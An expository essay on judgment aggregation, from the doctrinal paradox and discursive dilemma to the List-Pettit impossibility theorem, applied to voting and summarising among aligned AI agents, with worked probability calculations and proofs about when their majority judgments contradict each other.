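# Judgment aggregation paradoxes and collective incoherence among aligned AI agents

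## The problem of combining judgments, from courts to AI agents

Judgment aggregation is the study of how a group can combine its members' answers to connected questions into one set of answers. Juries, committees, expert panels and groups of AI agents all face this task. It is difficult because even when each member reasons correctly, an ordinary vote can produce group answers that contradict each other.

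The standard example is a court of three judges who must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. Under the law, the defendant is liable if and only if there was a valid contract and the defendant breached it. The judges disagree as follows.

| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | yes | no | no |
| Judge 2 | no | yes | no |
| Judge 3 | yes | yes | yes |
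| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each judge reasons correctly from their own findings. Judges 1 and 2 each think one of the two conditions fails, so they find the defendant not liable, while judge 3 thinks both hold and finds the defendant liable. If the court votes on the outcome, the defendant wins by two to one. If it votes on the issues and then applies the law to the results, it finds a contract (judges 1 and 3) and a breach (judges 2 and 3), so the defendant loses. The verdict depends on whether the judges vote on the outcome or the issues. This can happen because only judge 3 belongs to both the majority that finds a contract and the majority that finds a breach.

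### From courts to any group that reasons

Two law professors at New York University, Kornhauser and Sager, described the problem in *Unpacking the Court* (1986). They objected that theories of judging treat the judge as a solitary figure, although appeal judges nearly always sit in panels. In their example, a defendant appeals a criminal conviction on two grounds, either of which would be enough to overturn it. One is that the confession was coerced, and the other is that the jury was improperly selected. One judge accepts only the first ground, another accepts only the second, and the third accepts neither. If the court votes on each issue separately, both grounds lose by two to one and the conviction stands, even though two of the three judges think the trial was defective. Kornhauser and Sager found that result unfair, but also saw a case for issue-by-issue voting because it helps a court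 keep its law on each issue coherent.

Surveys often credit the contract case to this 1986 article, but List and Pettit's *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (2002) traces it to Kornhauser and Sager's *The One and the Many* (1993). Kornhauser had named the problem the "doctrinal paradox" in 1992. *The One and the Many* argues that neither way of voting is always better. It recommends that when the two ways conflict, the judges discuss the conflict and hold a "metavote" on which method to use in that case. They might consider how serious the consequences are, whether the issues are independent, and whether the outcome or the reasoning matters more.

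Others had noticed the pattern much earlier. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation* lists the mathematician Poisson in 1837 and the Italian legal theorist Vacca in 1921. Condorcet had shown a closely related problem in 1785, when he proved that majorities can prefer x to y, y to z, and z to x.

The same problem can arise outside the courts. In *Deliberative Democracy and the Discursive Dilemma*, the philosopher Philip Pettit (2001) imagined an employee-owned company whose workers must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy protection against electrocution. They agree to do so only if the danger is serious and the protection would work. Their opinions can split exactly as the judges' did, even though no legal doctrine is involved. In a second example, either of two reasons is enough, as in the criminal appeal. The employees will introduce a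 time clock if it would raise productivity or if it would reassure everyone that colleagues are doing their share of the work. Majorities can reject each reason even though a majority wants the clock.

Pettit called this the discursive dilemma. He chose "discursive" because the problem can arise in any group that judges on the basis of reasons, and "dilemma" because it is strictly a choice between two options with drawbacks, not a paradox. If each member reasons properly and the group decides every question by majority vote, its collective views may be inconsistent. To keep them consistent, the group will sometimes have to overrule a majority of its members on some question.

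List (2009), in *The theory of judgment aggregation*, credits the general reading of the problem to Pettit, to Brennan (2001), in *Collective coherence?*, and to his own work with Pettit. It differs slightly from the lawyers' version, in which Kornhauser and Sager pointed out that two voting procedures can give opposite verdicts. On the general reading, the majority judgments in the bottom row of the table are already inconsistent, because a majority accepts that there was a contract, a majority accepts that there was a breach, and a majority denies the liability that follows from the two. One can see this conflict without deciding which questions are the reasons and which is the outcome.

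The questions can also come up at different times. List and Pettit describe a political party that votes in January to cut taxes and in June to raise defence spending. In September it must decide whether to cut other spending, and its earlier votes bear on the answer. Any group with past decisions on record will keep facing this problem.

### The vocabulary

List and Pettit also gave the subject its first formal model, and most later work uses some version of it. Let p stand for "there was a valid contract" and q for "there was a breach". The symbol ∧ means "and", and ¬ means "not". By law, the defendant is liable if and only if p and q are both true, so p ∧ q can stand for "the defendant is liable".

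The *agenda* is the set of propositions on which the group must judge, together with their negations. Written X, the court's agenda is

X = {p, ¬p, q, ¬q, p ∧ q, ¬(p ∧ q)}.

A *judgment set* is the set of propositions on the agenda that one member, or the group, accepts. Member i's judgment set is Jᵢ, a subset of X. For the three judges:

J₁ = {p, ¬q, ¬(p ∧ q)}
J₂ = {¬p, q, ¬(p ∧ q)}
J₃ = {p, q, p ∧ q}

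A *profile* is the list of all the members' judgment sets, here (J₁, J₂, J₃). An *aggregation rule* is a function F that turns each profile into a collective judgment set J = F(J₁, …, Jₙ), where n is the number of members. Majority voting on every proposition is one such rule:

F(J₁, …, Jₙ) = {φ ∈ X : φ ∈ Jᵢ for more than n/2 of the members i}.

Here φ is any proposition on the agenda. Applied to the court, this rule yields {p, q, ¬(p ∧ q)}.

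A judgment set is *complete* if it contains φ or ¬φ for each proposition φ on the agenda. It is *consistent* if everything in it could be true together. The court has answered every question, so its majority set is complete, but the set is inconsistent because p and q cannot both be true while p ∧ q is false. *Collective rationality* is the requirement that the group's set be both consistent and complete.

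Accepting or rejecting each of p, q and p ∧ q gives eight complete judgment sets. Only four are consistent, because the answers on p and q determine the answer on p ∧ q. Three judges, each choosing one of these four sets, can produce 64 profiles, and a satisfactory rule must return a consistent set for every profile.

Definitions of consistency differ between authors. In List and Pettit's original model, a set is consistent as long as it never contains both a proposition and its negation. The court's majority set meets that standard but fails a separate condition, *deductive closure*, which requires a set to contain every proposition on the agenda that follows from its other members. List's later review and most of the literature use the stronger sense of consistency given above, which the court's set also fails.

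The terms *premise* and *conclusion* come from the legal version of the problem. A premise is a question whose answer helps settle another question, the conclusion. A court follows a premise-based procedure if it votes on the issues and derives the verdict from the results, and a conclusion-based procedure if it votes only on the verdict.

### Where AI systems combine judgments

Computer scientists faced a version of this problem well before language models. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's examples include sensors that disagree and databases that have to be merged into a consistent whole. Dietrich and List (2026), in *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, add the case in which "the inputs of several AI agents need to be combined". Developers now combine AI agents' inputs in several different ways.

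The simplest method is to run a model several times on one question and take the most common answer. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) formalizes this for a group of agents. Each agent produces a reasoning trace and a final answer, and the majority vote counts only the final answers. In the court's terms, this is a vote on the outcome. The agents may have taken a position on every intermediate question, but those positions are not counted.

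Developers also use panels of models to grade other models' work. *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving* (2025) describes a panel by Chan and colleagues that assesses written responses by majority vote and averages the scores when the task calls for a number. If the panel grades on several criteria and also gives an overall pass or fail, its agenda has the same structure as the court's.

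A third arrangement divides the conditions among reviewers. One agent might check that a piece of software passes its tests, another might check that it leaks no private data, and a short program would release the software if both approve. This is a premise-based procedure with a single voter on each premise. No two agents answer the same question, so no majorities can conflict. The court's problem returns when several agents check each condition or when the agents also vote on whether to release.

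Agents can also stand in for different people. *An Electoral Approach to Diversify LLM-based Multi-Agent Collective Decision-Making* (Zhao, Wang and Peng, 2024) cites two examples. Jarrett and colleagues train language models as digital proxies for individuals' preferences, and Hamilton uses nine separately trained models to play the judges of the US Supreme Court and decide cases by vote.

In all these examples, somebody wrote down how the answers combine, but often there is no written rule. Zhao and colleagues surveyed 52 systems built on language models and found that most either let one agent decide, which was the more common method, or used plurality voting, where the most popular option wins. The deciding agent, given a name such as "leader", "judge", "inspector" or "QA-Checker", often heard from the others first. *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective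 Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* (2026) prints the instructions for one such agent, which has to review all the other agents' responses and reach "a single, coherent conclusion". The instructions don't cover what it should do if the responses, taken together, are inconsistent.

Dietrich and List distinguish between explicit and implicit voting. An election is explicit. Voting is implicit, or "with one's feet", when a herd chooses its direction through its members' movements, but there is still a function from what the individuals do to what the group does. By the same reasoning, an agent that summarises other agents' answers applies an aggregation rule, and so does a pipeline that passes one agent's output to the next. As with a ballot, one can ask whether the output of these rules is consistent and whose judgments it depends on.

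Getting an answer is harder with a summarising agent than with majority voting, where anyone can work out from the rule what happens in all 64 profiles of the court. The agent's rule is whatever the model happens to do. Language models usually generate text with some randomness, so the same set of answers may produce different summaries on different runs, in which case the summary is not strictly a function of the profile. Zhao and colleagues call such a system "dictatorial", but the word has a narrower meaning in the theory of judgment aggregation, where a dictatorship is a rule under which the group's judgment set always equals that of one fixed member, whatever the others think. An agent that changes its mind after reading the others' answers may have sole power to decide without being a dictator in that sense.

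### Aligned agents with one principal or several

Confused or disloyal members can make a group's judgments incoherent. To see how much of the problem remains without them, we can suppose that every member is aligned. An AI agent's *principal* is the person or body it acts for, and an agent is *aligned* if its judgments are those its principal would endorse given the agent's evidence. Whether any existing model meets this definition is a separate question. A principal who reasons well would not endorse a contradiction, so an aligned agent's own judgment set is consistent. The agent can still be wrong, because its evidence can be misleading.

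Aligned agents can disagree for two reasons, one of which is that they have different information. Suppose a hospital asks three agents whether to buy a new scanner. One has read the old machine's maintenance records, another the suppliers' offers, and the third the forecasts of patient numbers. All three serve the hospital and apply its standards. If they could share everything they had read, they would agree, at least when those standards support only one answer for a given body of evidence. In practice, long documents, confidentiality and cost may prevent them from sharing it all.

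Now suppose three households in one building, each with its own agent, are deciding on a renovation. The agents can read the same documents and still disagree on whether lower heating bills are worth six months of noise, because the households disagree. More evidence will not resolve this disagreement. Each agent is aligned with its own household, and the group has no single principal whose endorsement could settle the question.

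In 1986, Kornhauser and Sager distinguished judgments from preferences. If one person prefers meat and another prefers fish, neither is mistaken, but if one thinks meat is healthier and the other thinks fish is, at least one of them is wrong, and the disagreement gives both a reason to reconsider. The hospital's agents disagree in this second way, about what is true or what the hospital's standards imply, and each agent's answer is evidence for the others.

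The households' agents may be in either position, and *The Many as One* (Kornhauser and Sager, 2004) gives a reason why this affects how much a contradiction matters. Three friends are choosing between a bistro and a rib restaurant. Patricia and Lisa care about the food, but Patricia thinks the bistro's is better and Lisa prefers the ribs. Jane also thinks the ribs are better, but she only wants somewhere close by, and the bistro is around the corner. If the friends vote on the restaurant, they choose the bistro. If they vote on the reasons, they decide that food quality is the test and that the ribs are better, which favours the rib restaurant. Kornhauser and Sager regard this as a paradox "in form only", because the friends should go to the bistro and don't owe anyone a consistent set of reasons for it.

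If the households' agents only report what their principals would like, the same may be true of them. This is no longer true once the group has to judge something that has a right answer regardless of anyone's wishes, such as whether the building's rules allow the work or whether the wiring is safe. Judgments of value, such as whether the costs fall fairly on the ground-floor flat, are harder to classify. Kornhauser and Sager discuss them separately from judgments of fact but still count them as judgments, because someone who calls the split unfair is claiming more than that they dislike it.

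## How aligned agents reach contradictory majorities, and how often

Suppose a software company asks three AI agents whether to release an update. The company is their only principal, and its one rule is to release the update if and only if it is secure (p) and lawful (q). The agents report as follows.

| | Secure (p)? | Lawful (q)? | Release (p ∧ q)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | yes | yes | yes |
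| Agent B | yes | no | no |
| Agent C | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

The answers split as the three judges' did, and each agent applies the rule correctly. B thinks the update is unlawful and C thinks it is insecure, and under the rule either finding is enough to hold the update back. Suppose the company would endorse each agent's answers if it saw what that agent had read. Then all three agents are aligned. But their majority answers are that the update is secure, that it is lawful, and that it should not go out, which together break the rule each agent followed.

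### Three majorities with no member in common

Majority voting cannot produce a contradiction between just two propositions. Any two majorities of the same group share at least one member, because each contains more than half the group. That member accepts both propositions and is consistent, so both can be true together. In the table, A is in the majorities for p and for q, B is in those for p and against release, and C is in those for q and against release.

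The argument fails with three propositions. Any two of the majorities still overlap, but no agent belongs to all three, so no agent holds the combination {p, q, ¬(p ∧ q)}. This combination is a *minimal inconsistent set*, meaning that its members cannot all be true, but removing any one leaves a consistent set. Each agent avoids the contradiction by rejecting a different member: A rejects ¬(p ∧ q), B rejects q and C rejects p.

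In a tutorial, the computer scientist Grossi calls an agenda "simple" if all its minimal inconsistent sets have only two members, as {p, ¬p} does. Majority voting works very well on a simple agenda. If the company asked only whether the update is secure and whether it is lawful, its agenda would be simple and the majority answers would always be consistent. If it also puts release to the vote, the majority answers can be inconsistent. The impossibility theorems extend this problem to a wide class of other rules.

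Majorities can contradict a shared rule even when the rule doesn't settle the conclusion in every case. Jamroga and Slavkovik, in *Some Complexity Results for Distance-Based Judgment Aggregation*, describe three robots that guard a building and see a person inside. By their shared rule, an unauthorised person with malicious intent counts as a dangerous intrusion, though there may be other kinds of intrusion. One robot thinks the person is malicious but authorised, and another thinks the person is unauthorised but harmless. Only the third thinks the person is both unauthorised and malicious, and only it sees an intrusion. The majority judgments are therefore that the person is unauthorised, that the person is malicious, and that there is no intrusion, which together violate the rule.

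Majorities can also contradict each other when the agents disagree about the rule and vote on it too. In an example from Dietrich and List, three experts vote on whether greenhouse gases will pass a certain level by 2050, whether passing it would leave the Arctic Ocean free of ice, and whether the ocean will be free of ice. The second claim is the rule. Majorities can accept the first two claims and reject the third.

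### When different systems read different parts of the record

The contradiction does little harm if one manager reads only the release vote in the agents' report. The manager holds the update back, as two of the three agents advised. The contradiction matters more when several systems act on the report and each reads a different part.

Suppose the company saves the three majority verdicts in a shared record. A deployment program ships any update that has a "yes" for both security and lawfulness, so it ships this one. A customer-service agent reads the "no" for release and tells customers that the company has withheld the update. An engineer who inspected either system alone would find nothing wrong with it, since each reads its entries correctly and acts as the company intended.

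In effect, the deployment program follows the premise-based procedure and the customer-service agent follows the conclusion-based one. List (2002) pointed out in *Complex Collective Decisions and the Probability of Collective Inconsistencies* that these procedures give different outcomes exactly when the majority judgments are inconsistent. The fault is therefore hard to find by testing, because a test set with no contradictory profile will not reveal it.

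The record can also mislead agents making later decisions. A month later, another team may ask whether it can reuse the update's data-collection code, and an agent that finds "lawful: yes" may approve. If someone asks a different agent why the company held the update back, that agent will find both conditions met and no reason for the refusal. It might wrongly infer that the company has a third, unwritten condition and apply it to the next update. Jamroga and Slavkovik give "consistent collective action" as one reason agents need collective judgments, and a record like this one cannot support it.

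### Would aligned agents with one principal disagree?

One might object that the example could not arise. The three agents serve the same company and apply the same rule, so if they disagree about whether the update is lawful, at least one of them is wrong or missing something. Agents that really wanted to serve the company would compare evidence until they agreed, and then would not need to vote.

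Combining evidence is better than counting votes when the agents can do it, as the objection says. Suppose only B has read a recent court ruling, and only C has read a report of a security flaw. Each agent's answers fit its own evidence. If all three read both documents, they might all conclude that the update is neither secure nor lawful, even though majorities had found it to be both. Or A might have a document showing that the developers had fixed both problems, and if all three read that too, they would all recommend release. The votes are the same in either case, so nobody can tell from them which conclusion the combined evidence would support.

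But length, cost or confidentiality can keep agents from sharing all their evidence, as in the hospital. If they exchange summaries instead, facts get lost. In *The Deliberative Illusion* (2026), groups of agents discussed cases that a single model had judged correctly when given all the facts. The groups' final judgments were wrong in 19.2% of these cases. The paper attributes such errors to facts that drop out of the discussion. It also found that the groups' majority views stayed close to what the underlying model would have answered anyway. Agents can therefore agree without having pooled what they know.

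Ambiguous instructions can also cause disagreement. The company asked for a lawful update but did not say where it had to be lawful. B might take this to mean every country where the company has customers, while A and C consider only its home country. C might take "secure" to mean free of any known flaw, while the others ask only whether an attacker could exploit one. If its wording allows all these readings, the company has no grounds to call any agent disloyal. The contradiction is then partly verbal, because the vote combines answers to different questions. The company can clear it up by saying what it meant. If it had never considered the matter, it first has to decide.

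The objection succeeds when the agents have the same evidence, read their instructions the same way, and apply standards that allow only one answer for that evidence. All aligned agents would then hold the same judgment set, and their majorities could not conflict. Copies of one model with identical inputs come close to this. Random sampling may still make their answers differ, but if only one answer fits the evidence, a copy that gives another is not aligned on that question. The objection is much weaker when a company uses several agents to divide up the reading, because the agents then have different evidence.

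### Counting the contradictory profiles

Only a particular pattern of disagreement produces a contradiction, and for three agents we can count how often it occurs. Each agent can accept both conditions, only p, only q, or neither, which gives 64 profiles, as for the three judges.

If two or more agents accept both conditions, release wins and the majorities are consistent. If no agent accepts both, then p and q cannot both win, because that would take four agents, two who accept only p and two who accept only q. A contradiction therefore requires exactly one agent who accepts both. Of the other two, one must accept only p and the other only q. Three agents can fill these roles in 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 ways, so 6 of the 64 profiles are contradictory. If each agent is equally likely to hold any of the four judgment sets, independently of the others, the chance of a contradiction is 6/64, or 9.4%.

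List showed that, in a group of any size, the majorities conflict if and only if more than half the members accept p, more than half accept q, and fewer than half accept both. He calculated that if all judgment sets are equally likely, the probability of a conflict is 9.4% for three members, 21.6% for eleven and 24.9% for 31, and approaches 25% as groups grow.

The limit is 25% because both conditions win a majority a quarter of the time, and in a large group almost every such case is a contradiction. When all four judgment sets are equally likely and the number of members is odd, p and q each win half the time. Each member's answers on p and q are independent, so the majority results are too. Only about a quarter of the members of a large group accept both conditions, which is far too few for release to win.

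The assumption that agents choose their judgments at random is unrealistic, and in large groups the result depends heavily on it. Suppose each member has a 26% probability of accepting both conditions, p and q, a 25% probability of accepting only p, 25% only q, and 24% neither. List found that the chance of a contradiction is still only 9.8% for three members, but it rises to 61% for 1,501 members and approaches 100% as the group grows. If the probabilities are instead 24% for both, 27% for only p, 25% for only q and 24% for neither, the chance of a contradiction approaches zero as the group grows, because slightly less than half the members accept q.

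For three agents the range is much narrower. If they draw their judgment sets independently from the same distribution, the chance of contradictory majorities is six times the product of the probabilities of "both", "only p" and "only q". This product is largest when each probability is one third, so the chance is at most 6/27, or about 22%.

### When each agent is better than chance

A more useful calculation takes into account that the agents are trying to find the truth. Suppose the update really is secure and lawful, and each agent judges each condition correctly with probability r. Suppose also that its judgments on the two conditions are independent of each other and of the other agents' judgments. The probabilities of the four judgment sets are then:

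- both conditions: r²
- only p: r(1 − r)
- only q: r(1 − r)
- neither: (1 − r)²

Each of the six contradictory profiles has probability r² × r(1 − r) × r(1 − r), so the chance of a contradiction among three agents is

6r⁴(1 − r)².

At r = 0.65 this comes to 6 × 0.1785 × 0.1225, or about 13%, which is close to the maximum at r = 2/3. Groups of more accurate agents contradict themselves less often: the chance is 9.8% at r = 0.8 and 3.9% at r = 0.9. The chance is also lower if the update fails a condition. At r = 0.65 it is 7.1% when one condition fails and 3.8% when both fail.

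For larger groups, let M(x) be the probability that more than half of the n agents accept a proposition when each accepts it with probability x. The chance of a contradiction is

M(r)² − M(r²).

Here M(r)² is the probability that each condition wins a majority. We subtract M(r²), the probability that more than half the agents accept both conditions, because release then also wins a majority and there is no contradiction. With r = 0.5, the formula gives List's figures for equally likely judgment sets. For more accurate agents, it gives the following results, again assuming the update is secure and lawful.

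| Number of agents | r = 0.65 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 13% | 10% |
| 11 | 43% | 14% |
| 31 | 73% | 5% |
| 101 | 94% | under 1% |

The columns differ because, by the law of large numbers, the share of agents in a large group who accept a proposition settles near the probability that each one accepts it. At r = 0.65, about 65% accept p and about 65% accept q, but only 0.65², or 42%, accept both, so each condition wins its vote and release loses. At r = 0.8, about 64% accept both, so release wins too. The dividing line is r = √0.5, or about 0.707, where r² equals one half. List proved that when both conditions hold and the agents' accuracy on each is above 0.5 but below this line, the probability of a contradiction approaches 1 as the group grows. Above the line, it approaches zero. It also approaches zero if at least one condition fails and the agents are better than chance, because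 a large group will reject both the failed condition and release.

Large groups of moderately accurate agents are most likely to contradict themselves when the update should be released. In these cases, the majority votes on the conditions are almost certain to be right. The vote on release goes wrong because an agent must be right about both conditions to recommend release, and more than half the agents are wrong about at least one.

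Each further condition makes contradictory majorities more likely. With k conditions that all hold, an agent accepts all of them with probability rᵏ, and List showed that the dividing line rises to the k-th root of one half, which is 79% accuracy for three conditions, 87% for five and 93% for ten. The effect is already large in small groups. If three agents are each 90% accurate on every item of a ten-item checklist, and the update passes every item, their majorities will contradict each other about 47% of the time. In some of those cases all three agents reject release, even though majorities approved every item.

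List compared contradictory majority judgments with the circular majority preferences that Condorcet discovered. He found that when voters are only slightly better than chance, cycles tend to disappear as the group grows, while contradictory judgments can become almost certain. He had little direct evidence of how often real groups contradict themselves, but cited a study by Brams, Kilgour and Zwicker of a 1990 referendum in California. On three related environmental propositions, fewer than 6% of the voters in their sample supported the combination of answers that won. That combination would presumably have lost a separate vote.

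The calculations assume that an agent's mistakes on the two conditions are independent, and List warned that the results depend heavily on this. An agent that investigates carefully may be right about both conditions, and one given bad documents may be wrong about both. If every agent is either right on both or wrong on both, none accepts only one condition when both hold, and the contradiction cannot occur. A weaker tendency to be right or wrong on both together also makes the contradiction rarer. The 13% for three agents is therefore better read as the result of one simple model than as a prediction for actual systems.

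### Why larger groups can also become consistent

Condorcet's jury theorem, from the 18th century, seems to conflict with the idea that aligned agents can reach contradictory majorities. It concerns a group that votes on a single yes-or-no question. If all members have the same probability of being right, that probability is above one half, and their judgments are independent, then the probability that the majority is right rises toward 1 as the group grows.

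Dietrich and List extended this to several connected questions in their Theorem 4. They consider the median rule, which takes the middle answer on each question and is the same as majority voting when the answers are yes or no. They assume that members are independent, share the same probabilities of giving each answer, and are competent on every question. For yes-or-no questions, being competent means having a better than even chance of being right, whatever the truth is. In a large enough group, the majority is then almost certain to be right on every question. Since the true answers are consistent, the probability that the majority's answers are inconsistent tends to zero as the group grows.

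List's earlier result, in which a contradiction becomes almost certain, is compatible with this theorem because his agents are not competent on every question. At r = 0.65, each agent has a 65% chance of being right about security and the same chance of being right about lawfulness. But when the update meets both conditions, each has only a 42% chance (r²) of being right about release. The theorem requires competence on the conclusion as well as the premises, so it doesn't apply to these agents. When r is above 0.707, r² is above one half, so the agents are competent on all three questions and both results imply that contradictions disappear in large groups.

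To know whether adding agents will help, a developer would therefore have to measure how often each agent gets the final recommendation right, particularly when the right answer is to release. Good scores on the separate conditions are not enough. A test set made up mostly of updates that should not be released would also be misleading, because an agent can correctly reject those even after getting one of the conditions wrong.

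Dietrich and List call the assumptions of their Theorem 4 "very unrealistic". They can replace the requirement that all members be equally accurate with the weaker one that members be competent on average. Independence is harder to defend, because members may have talked to each other or relied on the same evidence. Members also will not be competent in every situation, because the evidence is sometimes misleading. In Theorem 5, they assume only that members *tend* to be competent, meaning that situations in which members do better than chance are at least as likely as equally strong situations in which they do worse. Larger groups are then still more reliable than smaller ones, but their reliability usually levels off below certainty.

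Dietrich and List (2004) studied an extreme case of this in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*. In their model, the facts influence the jurors only through evidence that they all share. They proved that as the jury grows, the probability of a correct verdict tends to the probability that the evidence is not misleading. Similarly, if a hundred agents read the same faulty security report, adding more agents may reduce mistakes in interpreting the report but cannot correct the errors in it.

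### Copies of one model

Agents that run on the same model may make the same mistakes in interpreting the evidence they share. Shared mistakes make contradictory majorities less common, but this doesn't help the principal because the agents' judgments are no more accurate.

Suppose three agents again have r = 0.65, and the update is both secure and lawful. If they err independently, their majorities contradict each other 13.1% of the time and are right about both conditions 52% of the time. If they always give the same answers, they never contradict each other, but they are right about both conditions only 42% of the time, the same as one agent alone. In an intermediate case, they all copy one set of answers four times out of five and otherwise judge independently. The contradiction rate then falls from 13.1% to 2.6%, but the majority's accuracy on each condition also falls, from 71.8% to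 66.4%, barely above a single agent's 65%. A low contradiction rate can therefore occur because the agents are accurate or merely because they tend to give the same answers.

If the agents make the same mistakes on just one condition, their majorities will be consistent. For example, they might all give the same answer on lawfulness, right or wrong, but differ on security. If they all say the update is lawful, each agent gives the same answer on release as on security, so the two majorities match. If they all say it is unlawful, they all reject release.

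Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, measured how strongly the errors of different voters correlate. They collected 174,384 votes from 28 language models on whether to approve or reject factual claims, mathematical solutions, computer programs and answers to questions that invite common misconceptions. They treated each vote as the result of a hidden score and estimated the correlation between two voters' scores, separately for items that deserved approval and items that didn't. When they ran the same model several times with some randomness, the median correlation was 1.00 and the mean was 0.84. Taking a majority of three such runs brought almost no improvement.

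Using different models helped only in part. For openly available models from different families, the average correlation was still about 0.6. In the simplest version of Li and Hai's model, if each voter is right with probability a and every pair of voters has correlation ρ, the error rate of an infinitely large majority is

Φ(−Φ⁻¹(a) / √ρ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. For agents that are right 80% of the time and have a correlation of 0.6, this gives an error rate of about 14%. Adding more agents could therefore never remove more than about a third of the original 20%.

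Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured the same problem as the number of effectively independent votes in a group of models. Nine models from seven families had to decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and Kohli took the majority view of 100 human annotators as the correct answer. The number of effective votes is k / (1 + (k − 1)φ), where k is the number of models and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine models and an average correlation of 0.391, this comes to 2.18. The models' majority was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model and about 94% if the models had erred independently. All nine were wrong together on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one.

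Models also make errors of this kind on legal questions like the one about the update. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models answered a multiple-choice question wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one of the models was right on 98.4%.

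Still, voting among repeated runs of one model can improve accuracy. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, compared single answers with the majority of five agents running on the same small model, Qwen2.5-7B. Average accuracy over seven tests rose from 72.1% to 76.9%. Most of the gain came from arithmetic, where accuracy rose from 81.4% to 99.0%, while accuracy on professional medicine barely changed (78.7% to 79.4%). This is probably because arithmetic errors are often random slips that differ from run to run, whereas gaps in medical knowledge are the same in every copy. Voting can correct the slips because the copies disagree, but on connected questions the same disagreement can split their votes as it did those of A, B and C.

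## What the impossibility theorems rule out

Majority voting can lead to contradictions. List and Pettit proved in 2002 that no threshold solves the problem, even if a developer requires two thirds of the agents, or all of them, to accept a proposition. Their theorem covers every rule that shares a few basic features with majority voting. Later theorems require fewer of these features, and on many agendas they still leave only rules that nobody would want.

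### The theorem of 2002

The theorem applies to any group of two or more members whose agenda contains two atomic propositions p and q, their conjunction p ∧ q, and the negations of all three. (An atomic proposition contains no "and", "or", "if" or "not".) The software company's agenda is an example, where p is "the update is secure", q is "the update is lawful" and p ∧ q is "release the update". As List notes, the result also holds if "p or q" or "if p, then q" replaces the conjunction. On such an agenda, no aggregation rule F satisfies all four of the following conditions.

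*Universal domain* requires F to return a result for every profile of consistent and complete judgment sets, which means all 64 profiles for the company's three agents. The developer may not assume that agents with similar training will never produce certain profiles. A pipeline that stops with an error on some combinations of answers violates this condition.

*Collective rationality* means that the group's judgments are always consistent and complete. Any program that consults the group's record will then find an answer to every question, and no two programs will act on conflicting answers.

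Under *anonymity*, the result stays the same if the members exchange judgment sets. For example, F(J₁, J₂, J₃) = F(J₂, J₃, J₁). This rules out giving extra weight to a larger model, a security specialist, or a lead agent with a casting vote.

*Systematicity* applies to any two propositions φ and ψ on the agenda and any two profiles. If exactly the same members accept φ in the first profile as accept ψ in the second, the group must accept φ in the first if and only if it accepts ψ in the second. This condition combines independence and neutrality. *Independence* requires the group's judgment on a proposition to depend only on the members' judgments on that proposition. The company's deployment program violates independence because it bases the release decision on the verdicts on security and lawfulness and ignores the agents' votes on release. *Neutrality* requires the same standard for every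 proposition. A rule is not neutral if it requires three votes for "secure" but only two for "lawful", or three for "secure" but only one for "insecure", since the negations are on the agenda too.

Together, anonymity and systematicity mean that whether a proposition is accepted depends only on how many agents support it. With three agents, such a rule is a list of the numbers of supporters (0, 1, 2 or 3) that lead to acceptance. There are 16 such lists, and majority voting is the one that contains 2 and 3.

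### Why all of these rules fail

All 16 rules fail on the profile of agents A, B and C. The table shows their judgments on p, q and "not both", which here means holding the update back.

| | Secure (p) | Lawful (q) | Hold back ¬(p ∧ q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | yes | yes | no |
| Agent B | yes | no | yes |
| Agent C | no | yes | yes |
| Supporters | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Each proposition has two supporters, so the group must accept all three or reject all three. If it accepts them, its judgments are inconsistent, because the company should release an update that is secure and lawful. If it rejects them, it must also accept their negations, by completeness. It then judges that the update is insecure and unlawful but that the company should release it, which is also inconsistent. This completes the proof for three agents.

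The argument does not depend on the threshold. A two-thirds rule accepts all three propositions, just as majority voting does. A rule that requires unanimity accepts none of them or their negations, so it leaves every question open. A rule that accepts whatever an odd number of agents accept would approve releasing an update that it classed as insecure and unlawful.

In a group of two, the conditions can conflict over even a single proposition. If one agent thinks the update is secure and the other does not, p and ¬p have one supporter each. The group must accept both, which is a contradiction, or neither, which leaves the question open. Any group with an even number of members can tie in this way. List and Pettit point out that the theorem also holds for odd groups, where ties cannot occur, so it does not depend on ties.

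Adding agents in pairs extends the three-agent argument to any larger odd group. One agent in each pair accepts both conditions, and the other accepts neither. The first adds one supporter each to p and q, and the second adds one to ¬(p ∧ q), so the three propositions still have equal support. In a group of n agents, each proposition has (n + 1)/2 supporters, which is 51 in a group of 101. The group must again accept all three or reject all three.

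### Dropping equal treatment of the agents

Dropping anonymity helps very little, though it may seem the easiest condition to give up. A company has no duty to treat its agents as equals, and it might sensibly give more weight to the ones with better track records. But List reports a theorem, published by Pauly and van Hees in 2006, that on the same agendas the only rules meeting the other three conditions are dictatorships.

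Weighted voting shows the difficulty. Suppose A's vote counts three times and B's and C's count twice each. Any two agents can then outvote the third, as in ordinary majority voting, and the contradiction returns. If B's and C's votes count only once each, A can outvote them together, so A is a dictator.

A short proof for three agents shows that every other rule leads to the same result. A set of agents is a *winning coalition* if the group accepts a proposition whenever exactly those agents accept it. Systematicity implies that the same coalitions win on every proposition. The proof also assumes that the group accepts whatever all its members accept.

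1. For any coalition, either it wins or the remaining agents do, but not both. When the coalition accepts p and the others accept ¬p, the group has to accept exactly one of the two.
2. Some agent wins alone. Suppose none did. By step 1, every pair would then win. In the table above, A and B accept p, and A and C accept q, so the group would accept both and would have to accept release. Only A accepts release, so A would win alone after all.
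3. Only one agent wins alone. Suppose A and C both did. Take a profile in which A accepts only p, C accepts only q, and B accepts neither. The group would accept p and q, and would have to accept release, which all three agents reject.
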